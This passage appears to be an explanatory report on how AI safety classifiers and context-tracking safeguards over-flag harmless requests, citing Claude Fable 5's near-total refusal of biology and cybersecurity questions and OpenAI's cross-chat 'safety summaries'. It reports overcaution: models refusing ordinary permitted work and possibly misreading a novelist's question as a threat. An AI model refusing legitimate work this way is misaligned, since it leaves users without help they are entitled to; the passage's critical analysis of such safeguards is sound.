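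An average false-alarm rate over all traffic can hide a much higher rate for some users. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026 with its own safeguards, refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions and about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Anthropic reports fewer false alarms for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but accepts that its classifiers will keep blocking some harmless work because it chose a wider safety margin for the model's greater hacking ability.

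OpenAI has since added context to safe completions. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to take earlier signs of danger into account when a later request looks ordinary. For risks that appear across separate chats, another model writes short "safety summaries", which ChatGPT uses only for serious concerns and keeps for a limited time. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not yet biology or hacking.

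In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates or a false-alarm rate, and a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. It found that users didn't meaningfully prefer ordinary chats with or without the summaries, but that comparison could easily miss a rare mistake, such as treating a novelist's question as a threat because of something in last week's chat.
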